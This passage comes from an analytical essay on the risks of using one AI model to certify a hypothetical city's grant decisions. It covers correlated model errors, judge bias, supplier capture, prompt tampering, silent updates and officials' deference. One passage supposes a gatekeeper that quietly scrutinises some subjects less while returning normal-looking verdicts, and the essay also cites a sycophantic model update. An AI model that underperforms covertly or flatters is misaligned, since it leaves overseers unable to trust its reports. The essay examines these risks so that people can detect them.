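There is better evidence for the risk to individuals. Researchers call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's models rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation of people who applied more widely, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

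This is an analogy, because pymetrics scores people on online games, not arguments. Some of the 4% may also have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, although every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, where the results were very close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had invented those applicants and made them similar on paper, so employers had less reason to reject the same people.

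### How often different models make the same mistakes

A funder could try to avoid monoculture by buying a different model from the one its neighbours use, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One innocent explanation is that some wrong answers are more nearly right than others, so good models converge on them.

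Newer measurements point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better in 400 pairs with known answers. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts such a correlation (ρ) into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

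effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten much weaker judges, built from five small open models, had a correlation of only 0.21 and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence bears on another, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, who also share errors but fewer of them. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time in the main test. The gap is wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with 0.1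 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Models can share misconceptions about a particular subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems to. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, but the two models still accepted the same false claims almost as often.

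These tasks all have answer keys, unlike a decision about a grant to a rowing club, so the results don't measure how often two gatekeepers would refuse the same grant. They do show that a second opinion from another company's model is less independent than it looks.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Even with 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). In another simulation, from *Monocultural Biases* (2026), language models trained to be assistants shut 17.3% of applicants out of every job, with rates ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The overall rate was 5.6% for base models, which lack that training.

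Monoculture helped applicants in one respect. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm a single vacancy and let applicants choose among offers, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model. The top-ranked applicants received many offers, took the ones they preferred, and left the other vacancies to others. Making many applications also mattered less. With one model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely if the firms' rankings were unrelated. This advantage depends on a fixed number of places, whereas Eastmere's gatekeeper can refuse the rowing club a certificate without giving one to anyone else.

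### Reviews that raise the same points

An officer who gets three reviews learns little from the last two if they repeat the first. Baumann and colleagues measured this repetition among the 75,800 reviews of papers under consideration at ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 15,899 of these reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. They turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and wording. They compared reviews by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

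They also generated reviews of 60 ICLR papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI reviews were more alike than two human reviews in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. The last column below converts their effect sizes into probabilities, assuming that similarities follow bell curves of equal width.

| Pairs of reviews compared | Similarity, human or mixed | Similarity, AI | Chance that a random AI pair is the more alike |
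|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews of different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 | 58% |
| The same, with similar lengths only | 0.471 | 0.480 | 54% |
| Simulated Claude reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 | 84% |
| Simulated GPT reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 | 99% |
| Simulated reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 85% |

The difference in real reviews is slight, since 50% would mean no difference. It is still statistically significant because there are so many reviews, and it appears in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. The gap for simulated GPT reviews is about nine times as large. A likely reason is that real reviewers used various models and instructions, while the simulation used one fixed set of instructions for each model. The use of stock phrases fits this explanation. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the simulated Claude reviews for 21.7%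 of papers, while the most common phrase in the real AI reviews appeared in 0.8%.

A mandatory gatekeeper would resemble the simulation more than the conference, because an institution would normally use one model with one set of criteria. So the simulated results are more relevant to Eastmere than their artificial setting suggests. But Baumann and colleagues point out that embeddings don't directly measure viewpoints. Two reviews can discuss the same weakness in the same words and disagree about whether it matters.

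Their figures for scores also need a human benchmark. AI and human scores correlated weakly (0.15), but the human reviewers' scores for the same papers correlated about as weakly with each other (0.14). The low correlation between AI and human scores therefore doesn't show that the models missed what the experts saw. AI reviewers' scores correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49), so a second AI score adds less to the first than a second human score would.

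Human scores predicted acceptance better (0.822 against 0.710), probably in part because averaging more human reviews gave a steadier score. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 0.798 against 0.751.

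### Proposals that grow alike

Rewriting papers to please an AI reviewer raises their scores and also makes them more alike. Baumann and colleagues compared the abstracts and introductions of their 60 papers before and after rewriting. The average similarity between papers rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a random pair of rewritten papers would be more alike than a random pair of originals about 76% of the time.

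That is a substantial shift for one round of editing, although every rewrite came from one company's models using four similar sets of instructions. Authors with varied tools and aims might converge less. The experiment also can't separate the reviewer's influence from the rewriting model's own habits, because every rewrite aimed for a higher score.

Evidence from grant proposals suggests that drafting with a language model can make proposals more alike even when people judge them. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH from two large universities, along with all the awards the agencies made public. It estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited, and how much the abstract differed from work the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with more AI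 involvement were more similar to recently funded work. Awards with high involvement were less distinctive than those with low involvement, by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and about 4 at the NIH.

The comparison is between proposals by the same researcher, so it doesn't merely show that unoriginal people use AI more. Style doesn't seem to explain the difference either. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the distinctiveness scores barely changed, which suggests that the ideas had changed as well as the wording. Still, people may use AI more when they are writing a safer proposal, and Qian and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shift.

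Applications with high AI involvement had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but there was no detectable difference at the NSF. If an approach succeeds more often, other applicants have a reason to copy it. A single gatekeeper would strengthen that incentive because all applicants would be writing for the same reader.

### Arguments that contradict what a model has learned

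Someone who judges reasons should be able to recognise a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges can do this. They assembled 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims, which included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7.

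The simplest test used bare assertions. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and gave the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers any reason. Every model showed such a gap, averaging 3.4 points in the worst case. Telling the judges to rate the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with it did not remove the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. The judges acknowledged the lack of evidence in 88% of their explanations for giving bare assertions high marks.

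Eastmere cares whether claims are true, so it might be glad of a gatekeeper that gives lower ratings to arguments for bleach cures, even though the judges had been told to rate only persuasiveness. Their failure to do so does harm when what the model has learned is wrong, out of date or disputed. Zahraei and colleagues tested the influence of training texts separately from any regard for truth. They invented a Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there was no truth to learn, and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. Its rating for the bare claim that Anvik is honest rose from 1 to 6, and its rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most striking examples, and the average shifts were between 1 and 2 points.

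The effect carried over to other kinds of judgement, but its size varied widely between models. One model marked a well-written essay down by 3.4 points when it reached a conclusion the model had learned to reject, while another marked it down by 0.24. Most of the models named in the results are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to infer from the study how large the gap is in the strongest current models.

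### Minority positions, new evidence and unwritten reasons

Suppose the parks department wants to switch off the lamps along the river because a local trial found less vandalism in the dark. A model trained on thousands of texts recommending street lighting would probably need more evidence to approve this than to approve new lamps. Some extra caution is justified, because a surprising result is more likely to be a fluke. But an official can phone the person who ran the trial, visit the river and change their mind, while a model's training ends on a fixed date.

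Supplying the evidence with the proposal may not be enough. In another of Zahraei and colleagues' tests, judges received an authoritative document that supported a claim they had learned to reject. They ignored the document in 19% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The claims were known misinformation, so ignoring the document led to the true answer, but a judge with this habit would also ignore a correct new finding.

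People with minority views are also at a disadvantage, because models learn from fewer texts that support those views. The form of their arguments may count against them as well. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of which arguments would change a person's mind with records of which ones had done so. The models gave more weight than people did to staying on topic and to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A model that judges this way would give a low rating to an argument from a residents' group that describes the riverbank from experience and cites nobody.

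Some good reasons are hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". After twenty years in the job, a parks officer may be sure that the boys who break benches will listen to the rowing coach, without being able to say why. In writing, this claim looks the same as it would from someone who has never met the coach. A colleague could give it weight because of the officer's record, but a gatekeeper that sees only the written reasons can't. The officer will then leave it out and write about vandalism in July instead. The city has grounds for being strict, because an official could make the same unexplained claim to favour a relative, but a rule that excludes such claims also excludes judgment based on experience.

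### Objections

Human reviewers also resist unfamiliar ideas, and nobody has shown that the average model is more conservative than the average expert. But human reviewers differ from one another, which can give an unusual idea several chances. Suppose an unconventional but sound paper has a 15% chance with any one committee. If the committees judge independently, it has a 56% chance of being accepted at least once in five attempts. A shared gatekeeper that rejects it once will probably reject it all five times. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which suggests that a different committee does give some rejected papers another chance.

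The same lottery also helps bad papers. A paper with a 5% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 23% chance of getting into at least one of five. Where a whole profession shares a prejudice, human committees are no more independent than models are. The reply therefore works best for ideas that divide experts. If nearly all experts dismiss an idea, a gatekeeper might even help it, provided the model had learned from a wider range of people.

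Another objection is that some narrowing is desirable, because officials should give reasons everyone can share. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people deciding fundamental political questions should appeal to values other citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, rather than to their own religion or philosophy. Otherwise some citizens would live under laws whose justification they had no reason to accept. A gatekeeper that refuses private or sectarian reasons could look like a way to enforce this standard.

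In 2009, Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defended the rival view that a law is justified if each citizen has a sufficient reason to accept it, even if no two citizens have the same reason. The police might support the rowing club because it would protect the benches, a church because it wants somewhere decent for the young to go, and the rowers because they like rowing. Gaus and Vallier would consider this agreement enough, but Rawls would still require the city to give an argument that people outside all three groups could accept, since they have to help pay for the club.

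Even Rawls's view gives an AI gatekeeper limited support. Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional questions and basic justice, not to an $80,000 grant, and later allowed people to argue from their own doctrines as long as they offered public reasons in due course. More importantly, the reasons a model scores highly may not be the ones citizens share. A list of criteria that the elected council debated and voted on would have a better claim to be a shared standard, but the model might still reward something else.

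A stronger objection is that a single gatekeeper makes decisions more consistent. Treating like cases alike is part of fairness, and Chinese courts have pressed judges towards uniform rulings on that ground. With one gatekeeper, approval in Eastmere's departments would not depend on who happened to read the reasons, but an error repeated consistently would always fall on the same people. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer need not wrong anybody, but an arbitrary rule applied across a whole market can, because the people it rejects have nowhere else to go. On this argument, consistency is a reason to use one gatekeeper within a city, but it becomes a reason against using the same one in every city.

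### When approved arguments become training data

Past approvals will affect future ones because Eastmere will keep the pages that earned certificates. New officers will copy them, and the city or its supplier may use them as examples when it next adjusts the model.

The range could narrow quickly. Suppose 80% of pages argue from statistics and 20% from local experience, and that both kinds describe equally good grants. The gatekeeper passes 90% of the statistical pages and 60% of the others. If each year's officers imitate the pages that passed the year before, the share arguing from experience falls to 14% after one year and about 3% after five, even if the gatekeeper never changes. If the supplier also trains the model on the approved pages, the pass rate for arguments from experience could fall below 60%, because the model would see fewer and fewer good examples of them.

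No study has followed a gatekeeper through several such rounds, but there is indirect evidence for each step. The Anvik experiment showed that a thousand documents can change how a small model rates arguments on a subject. Zahraei and colleagues warn that a supplier could do this deliberately, by training a judge on texts that favour a company or a public figure. An archive of approved pages could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. As for drafting, Qian and colleagues note that language models learn from published papers and public records of funded projects, and suggest this may be why AI-assisted proposals resemble recently funded ones.

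The archive won't correct this narrowing either, because it holds no record of how the refused grants would have turned out.

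## Who controls the gatekeeper

When one gatekeeper decides which arguments succeed across a whole city, anyone who can influence it gains far more than they would by winning over one official. Capture occurs when a party with a stake in the gatekeeper's verdicts controls it or steadily influences it.

The idea comes from the study of government regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Much depends on who takes part. If a rule costs each of a million customers $1 a year and brings ten firms $100,000 each, the firms have a reason to pay lobbyists, but customers have no reason even to read the rule.

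Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits tended to be tighter where railways carried freight over short distances, on which trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. The farmers' success suggests that any well-organised group can shape a rule in its favour, whether or not it is in the regulated industry. In Eastmere, a company that receives several grants a year would care a great deal about a single sentence in the gatekeeper's criteria that few residents would ever see.

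### Certifiers paid by those they certify

Financial markets have long relied on private firms whose approval other companies need, and lawyers call these firms gatekeepers too. The standard example is the auditor, who checks a company's accounts before investors rely on them. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews what economists and lawyers have learned about such firms and applies it to businesses that audit AI systems. The paper bears on Eastmere only by analogy, because it concerns people who check AI systems, not an AI system that checks people.

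In theory, an auditor stays honest because it has less to gain from a fraud than its client does and more to lose, since its reputation attracts its other clients. Where the law requires an auditor's signature, the auditor can stop a fraud by withholding it. Langenbucher describes several ways this can fail. Outsiders often can't tell that a certifier did poor work, even afterwards. One large client's fees can matter more to a firm than its reputation, and some firms profit from being known as accommodating. The risk is especially high when the certifier also sells its client advice.

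Before the 2008 financial crisis, several laws referred to the ratings of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Borrowers therefore needed a rating whether or not investors thought it was any good. A hard veto would give a gatekeeper's supplier the same kind of guaranteed demand. After the crisis, the United States removed some of these references and the European Union told public bodies not to rely on ratings mechanically. But borrowers still pay for their own ratings, and a few agencies still dominate the market.

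The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard also led to reform. After Enron, an American law created a public overseer for auditors and put a committee of the client's board in charge of them. It also barred auditors from selling the client various kinds of advice, but the client still pays the auditor.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much it can matter who controls the gatekeeper. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that these auditors found 7% of plants breaking the limit on particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant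 falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment.

Eastmere would pay for the gatekeeper that reviews its own departments' proposals. The departments wouldn't choose the gatekeeper themselves, but they work for the same mayor as the people who renew its contract, and they could complain if they found it obstructive. Before signing a contract, a buyer can also run last year's proposals through three models and choose the one that refuses the fewest.

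The supplier may also sell other products to the same customer. If the gatekeeper contract brings in $100,000 a year, and the company also sells a drafting assistant to 3,000 city staff at $20 a month each, the assistant brings in $720,000 a year. The company would have a commercial reason to keep refusals rare. WISeR's vendors have the opposite incentive, because they earn a share of the spending that Medicare avoids.

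### The Delve allegations

A dispute about the American start-up Delve offers an analogy, although accountants rather than an AI system had to give the final approval. Delve's software prepares material for human certifiers. It helps companies obtain security reports, including reports under SOC 2, a standard developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Businesses often ask a supplier for such a report before trusting it with their data. Under the AICPA's rules, a licensed accountant who is independent of the company must form the opinion in the report.

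In an anonymous post in March 2026, a writer who claimed to work for a former Delve customer alleged that Delve's customers were getting nearly identical reports, that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that the audit firms merely signed them. TechCrunch reported the allegations and Delve's denial. Delve called the post misleading. It said that it issues no reports itself, that independent auditors reach their own opinions, and that it offers customers templates, as its competitors do. Delve and Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it, parted ways in April, but that doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

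Similar wording would prove little by itself, since the reports follow a common standard and many young companies use the same cloud services. A conclusion written before the evidence arrived would be much more serious, because the evidence could not have affected it. Eastmere could test its gatekeeper for this fault by submitting pages with the evidence removed and counting how many it still certifies.

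### Instructions, training and records

The easiest way to change the verdicts of Eastmere's gatekeeper is to edit its written criteria. An added sentence telling the model to prefer projects "consistent with the riverfront plan" would favour whoever drew up the plan. If the council treats the criteria as a software setting, nobody has to vote on the change. Very little text is needed. DOGE staff used a short prompt to pick out US humanities grants for cancellation.

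One person may be enough to make such a change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had altered the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, and it then published the instructions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and bizarre. If someone altered Eastmere's gatekeeper, an officer whose grant it refused would see only that refusal, which would look much like any other.

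The company that trains the model has a less visible kind of control, because training affects how the model interprets any criteria it receives. People with access to the training can bias the model's verdicts. Customers can rarely inspect the training data, so they would have to look for bias in the verdicts.

Detecting favouritism requires logs that record each page, the verdict, and the model version and instructions that produced it. People without access to the logs can only complain about individual cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had to sue to get records of how WISeR's vendors were performing. If Eastmere's contract lets the supplier keep the logs as a trade secret, the city might have to ask the supplier for evidence about the city's own decisions.

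The logs are also valuable to anyone who wants to influence the city. They show what every department hopes to fund before the council hears of it, and which phrases tend to get a certificate. A supplier's employee, or an official with a friend in consulting, could sell this information without changing any verdicts.

### How an update changes the standard

Eastmere's standard can change without anyone in the city deciding to change it. The city's software sends each page to a model identified by a general product name, which the supplier can reassign to a new version overnight. The criteria stay the same, but a different model now applies them, so the rowing club's page could fail one day and pass the next.

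In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put identical questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. This was partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to work through the problem step by step. Much better models have replaced both versions, but the example shows that an update can make a model worse at one task while its maker improves it in other ways.

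A change in a gatekeeper's tone could matter more than a loss of ability, because a more agreeable reviewer will pass more proposals, including bad ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem.

Even a small shift has a noticeable effect. The table is for a gatekeeper that scores pages out of 10 with a pass mark of 6. Scores for good and bad grants are assumed to follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point, centred so that 90% of good grants and 20% of bad ones pass. The table covers the 480 good and 120 bad grants that Eastmere's officials approve.

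| Effect of the update on every score | Good grants certified (of 480) | Bad grants certified (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point lower | 376 | 11 |
| No change | 432 | 24 |
| Half a point higher | 462 | 44 |

An update that adds half a point to every score would nearly double the number of bad grants that pass. The city might not notice for some time, because in a month with 50 applications it would issue about 42 certificates instead of 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

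Suppliers often let customers keep using a fixed version of a model for a while, but they eventually withdraw it. A city can avoid forced updates by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The city would then control when the model changes, though it would still depend on whoever trained it. An unchanged model would also become outdated, and proposers would have more time to learn how it tends to respond.

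### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his claims that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its main task as overseeing tenders by assessing each submission independently and objectively. If Diella could also reject bids, it would be close to a full gatekeeper, although it would judge companies' offers as well as reasons.

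Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens deal with the bureaucracy. According to Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper, it was developed with Microsoft by the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which reports directly to Rama. The presidential decree appointing the new government also made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Rama therefore controlled Diella from the start, even though it was supposed to keep his own government's contracts free of corruption.

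In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, as Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports. The two officials were put under house arrest. (The case is separate from a false story that pro-Kremlin accounts had spread some weeks earlier, which Tirana Times also covered.)

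IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency, AKSHI, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

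The director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies face unproven charges. None had been indicted by August 2026, and ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) describes the agency as still under investigation in September. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

The case therefore offers no evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but it matters here because the accused officials ran the agency that built and operated the system. In a January 2026 story reposted by Alfa Press, the *New York Times* asked whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or give it inaccurate data. Dr Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in the story, said that "only time will tell", but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation.

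AKSHI's influence also extends beyond Diella. The agency, which is accused of rigging tenders, planned to modernise the public procurement system through which the country runs its tenders. According to Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (2026), this was the largest of the ten main projects that the agency planned to put out to tender in 2026. The agency budgeted about 1.15 billion lek (roughly €12 million) for it that year, with support from World Bank loans.

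Nearly a year after Diella's appointment, the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee the system. Accounts of the timetable also differ. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, published on 7 October 2026, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said procurement would start using AI that autumn. The government Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, which is undated, says the minister is aiming for the autumn of "next year". The agency adds that the United Nations' project services office will give the state's central purchasing body six months of technical support. The UN office doesn't answer to Rama, but its role is to support the purchasing body rather than supervise it.

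On 17 November Rama presented a new centralised procurement system. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) says that AI will analyse risk in the system, and 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* says that Diella will oversee the process, with more than 40 registers available at a click. If Diella relies on those registers, the people who maintain them also have some control over it. For example, someone could influence its assessment of a company by removing the company's tax debt from a register, without changing the AI model.

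Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which will handle several procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that losing bidders will be able to check the records by hand and that people will still make the decisions. The announced role had changed in fourteen months from assessing every bid to helping the people who decide. It may change back, since 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that the government aims to conduct procurement entirely through AI.

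Leaving the decision to people weakens the original promise, because the person who signs the contract can still take a bribe. It also limits anyone who controlled Diella, who could hide a warning about a favoured company but would still need an official to award it the contract. Manual checks would help most if losing bidders could see the warnings and officials' reasons for overriding them, as well as the final scores.

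### The government as a customer

A government can also influence models it neither built nor runs by choosing which ones to buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order telling US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

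The order's aim is reasonable, because a public body that relies on a model's judgement should want to know whether the model's maker has biased it. The order encourages vendors to disclose the instructions and test results behind a model. But the government, which has political opinions of its own, is both the customer and the judge of whether a vendor has complied. A vendor that could lose a large contract has a reason to make its model avoid any answer an official might call partisan.

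The neutrality principle also exempts judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. An agency could apparently buy a neutral model, instruct it to refuse grants on partisan grounds, and still comply with the order. When a model is used as a gatekeeper, the agency's instructions may therefore matter more than how the vendor trained it.

Federal demands could affect Eastmere if the vendor sells everyone the same model, but companies can also make special versions for large customers, as Anthropic's separate arrangements for the US military suggest. Other governments impose requirements directly. China's 2023 rules oblige public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. A city that ran one of these models to avoid a supplier's updates would need to check how it handles arguments on subjects that Beijing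 considers sensitive.

### What the model itself favours

A gatekeeper can favour some proposers even if nobody has tried to influence it. For instance, it may prefer text that its own model wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models comparing summaries of news articles tended to score their own higher than others that people considered equally good. The researchers then trained models to recognise their own text better, and the more a model improved at this, the more strongly it favoured that text.

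Recognition may not fully explain why models favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A model's own writing is predictable to it almost by definition. If predictability explains the bias, the gatekeeper would also favour other writers who share its style, and would mark down an officer whose style is unusual.

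These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the bias may be larger or smaller in current models. If it raised scores by half a point on Eastmere's scale, 96% of the good grants and 37% of the bad ones would pass for a department that drafted with the gatekeeper's own model, compared with 90% and 20% for a department that didn't. Every department would then have a reason to buy its drafting software from the gatekeeper's supplier. The supplier would profit from the bias without having planned it, and would have little reason to look for it.

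A model might also put less effort into some subjects than others without showing it. Suppose Eastmere's gatekeeper normally stops 80% of bad grants, but carelessly reads proposals that involve guns and stops only 50% of the bad ones.

A careless assessment would be harder for the city to detect than an open refusal to assess a proposal, because the gatekeeper would still return a normal-looking certificate or list of objections.

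The case is hypothetical. Such a gap does not necessarily mean that the model is helping a particular person or company. Eastmere could test for a gap by submitting the same budget and evidence for a rowing club and a shooting club.

### Compared with corruptible officials

People can be corrupted too. If the Albanian prosecutors are right, officials took cash and somebody threatened a bidder's life. Neither bribes nor threats would work on a language model. The human auditors in Gujarat passed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit.

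A model is also easier to investigate than an official. The city can give it a thousand invented proposals that differ only in the recipient's name and see whether the verdicts change. Officials given the same test would soon notice it. An official who favours a cousin leaves no written record of doing so, but an auditor can read the model's instructions and, if the logs are complete, see who changed them and when.

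Corrupting a single gatekeeper affects every decision. Suppose Eastmere has 20 reviewers, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt. On average, corrupt reviewers would handle 5% of grants. If one gatekeeper replaces them, and any of three administrators can edit its instructions alone, each administrator with the same 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). That person could affect every grant in the city. Requiring two of the three to agree on any edit lowers the risk to about 0.7%, the chance that at least two are corrupt.

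That last figure assumes each administrator's honesty is independent of the others', which may be wrong if the same person appointed them all or they have worked together for years. The Albanian charges name both the director and the deputy director of one agency. If those charges are proved, a rule requiring both to sign would have offered little protection.

A corrupt administrator's power also depends on the gatekeeper's place in the process. Under Eastmere's hard veto, an official must also approve each grant, so someone who controlled the gatekeeper could not get a grant through alone. If they made it pass everything, the city would again rely only on its officials, who approve 480 good grants and 120 bad ones. They could do more damage by refusing their rivals' grants, especially if they were competing for the same money. Where software can approve a request without a human decision,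 as in WISeR, whoever controlled the software could direct the money to their friends.

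## How people come to defer to the verdict

That protection lasts only while Eastmere's officials keep judging each grant for themselves. Suppose the model reads every proposal first and the officials then sign whatever it certifies. Of the 1,000 grants, 540 good ones and 80 bad ones would pass, the same numbers as if the model decided alone, so the officials' signatures would no longer provide a second check. If the officials still judged independently, 432 good ones and 24 bad ones would pass.

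Deference can develop gradually. For each additional tenth of the certified files that officials sign without reading, they approve about 11 more good grants and 6 more bad ones.

Even complete deference gives better results here than having no gatekeeper, since officials alone would pass 480 good grants and 120 bad ones. But deference exposes the city to any fault in the model. An update that added half a point to every score would raise the number of bad grants passed from 80 to about 147, compared with 44 if the officials still used their own judgment. Anyone who captured the gatekeeper could also get a grant paid without persuading any official.

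### What it costs to disagree

An official who agrees with a certificate only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to read the page, work out what is wrong with it, and write and sign an explanation. Disagreeing can also be riskier. If a grant fails, an official who paid it with a certificate can point to the certificate, but one who paid it against the model's advice has ignored a warning that is still in the file.

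Suppose Eastmere has a comply-or-explain rule, and the head of parks believes the model was wrong to refuse the rowing club. If q is the chance that the head is right, overriding the model is worthwhile for the head when

q × gain > effort + (1 − q) × blame

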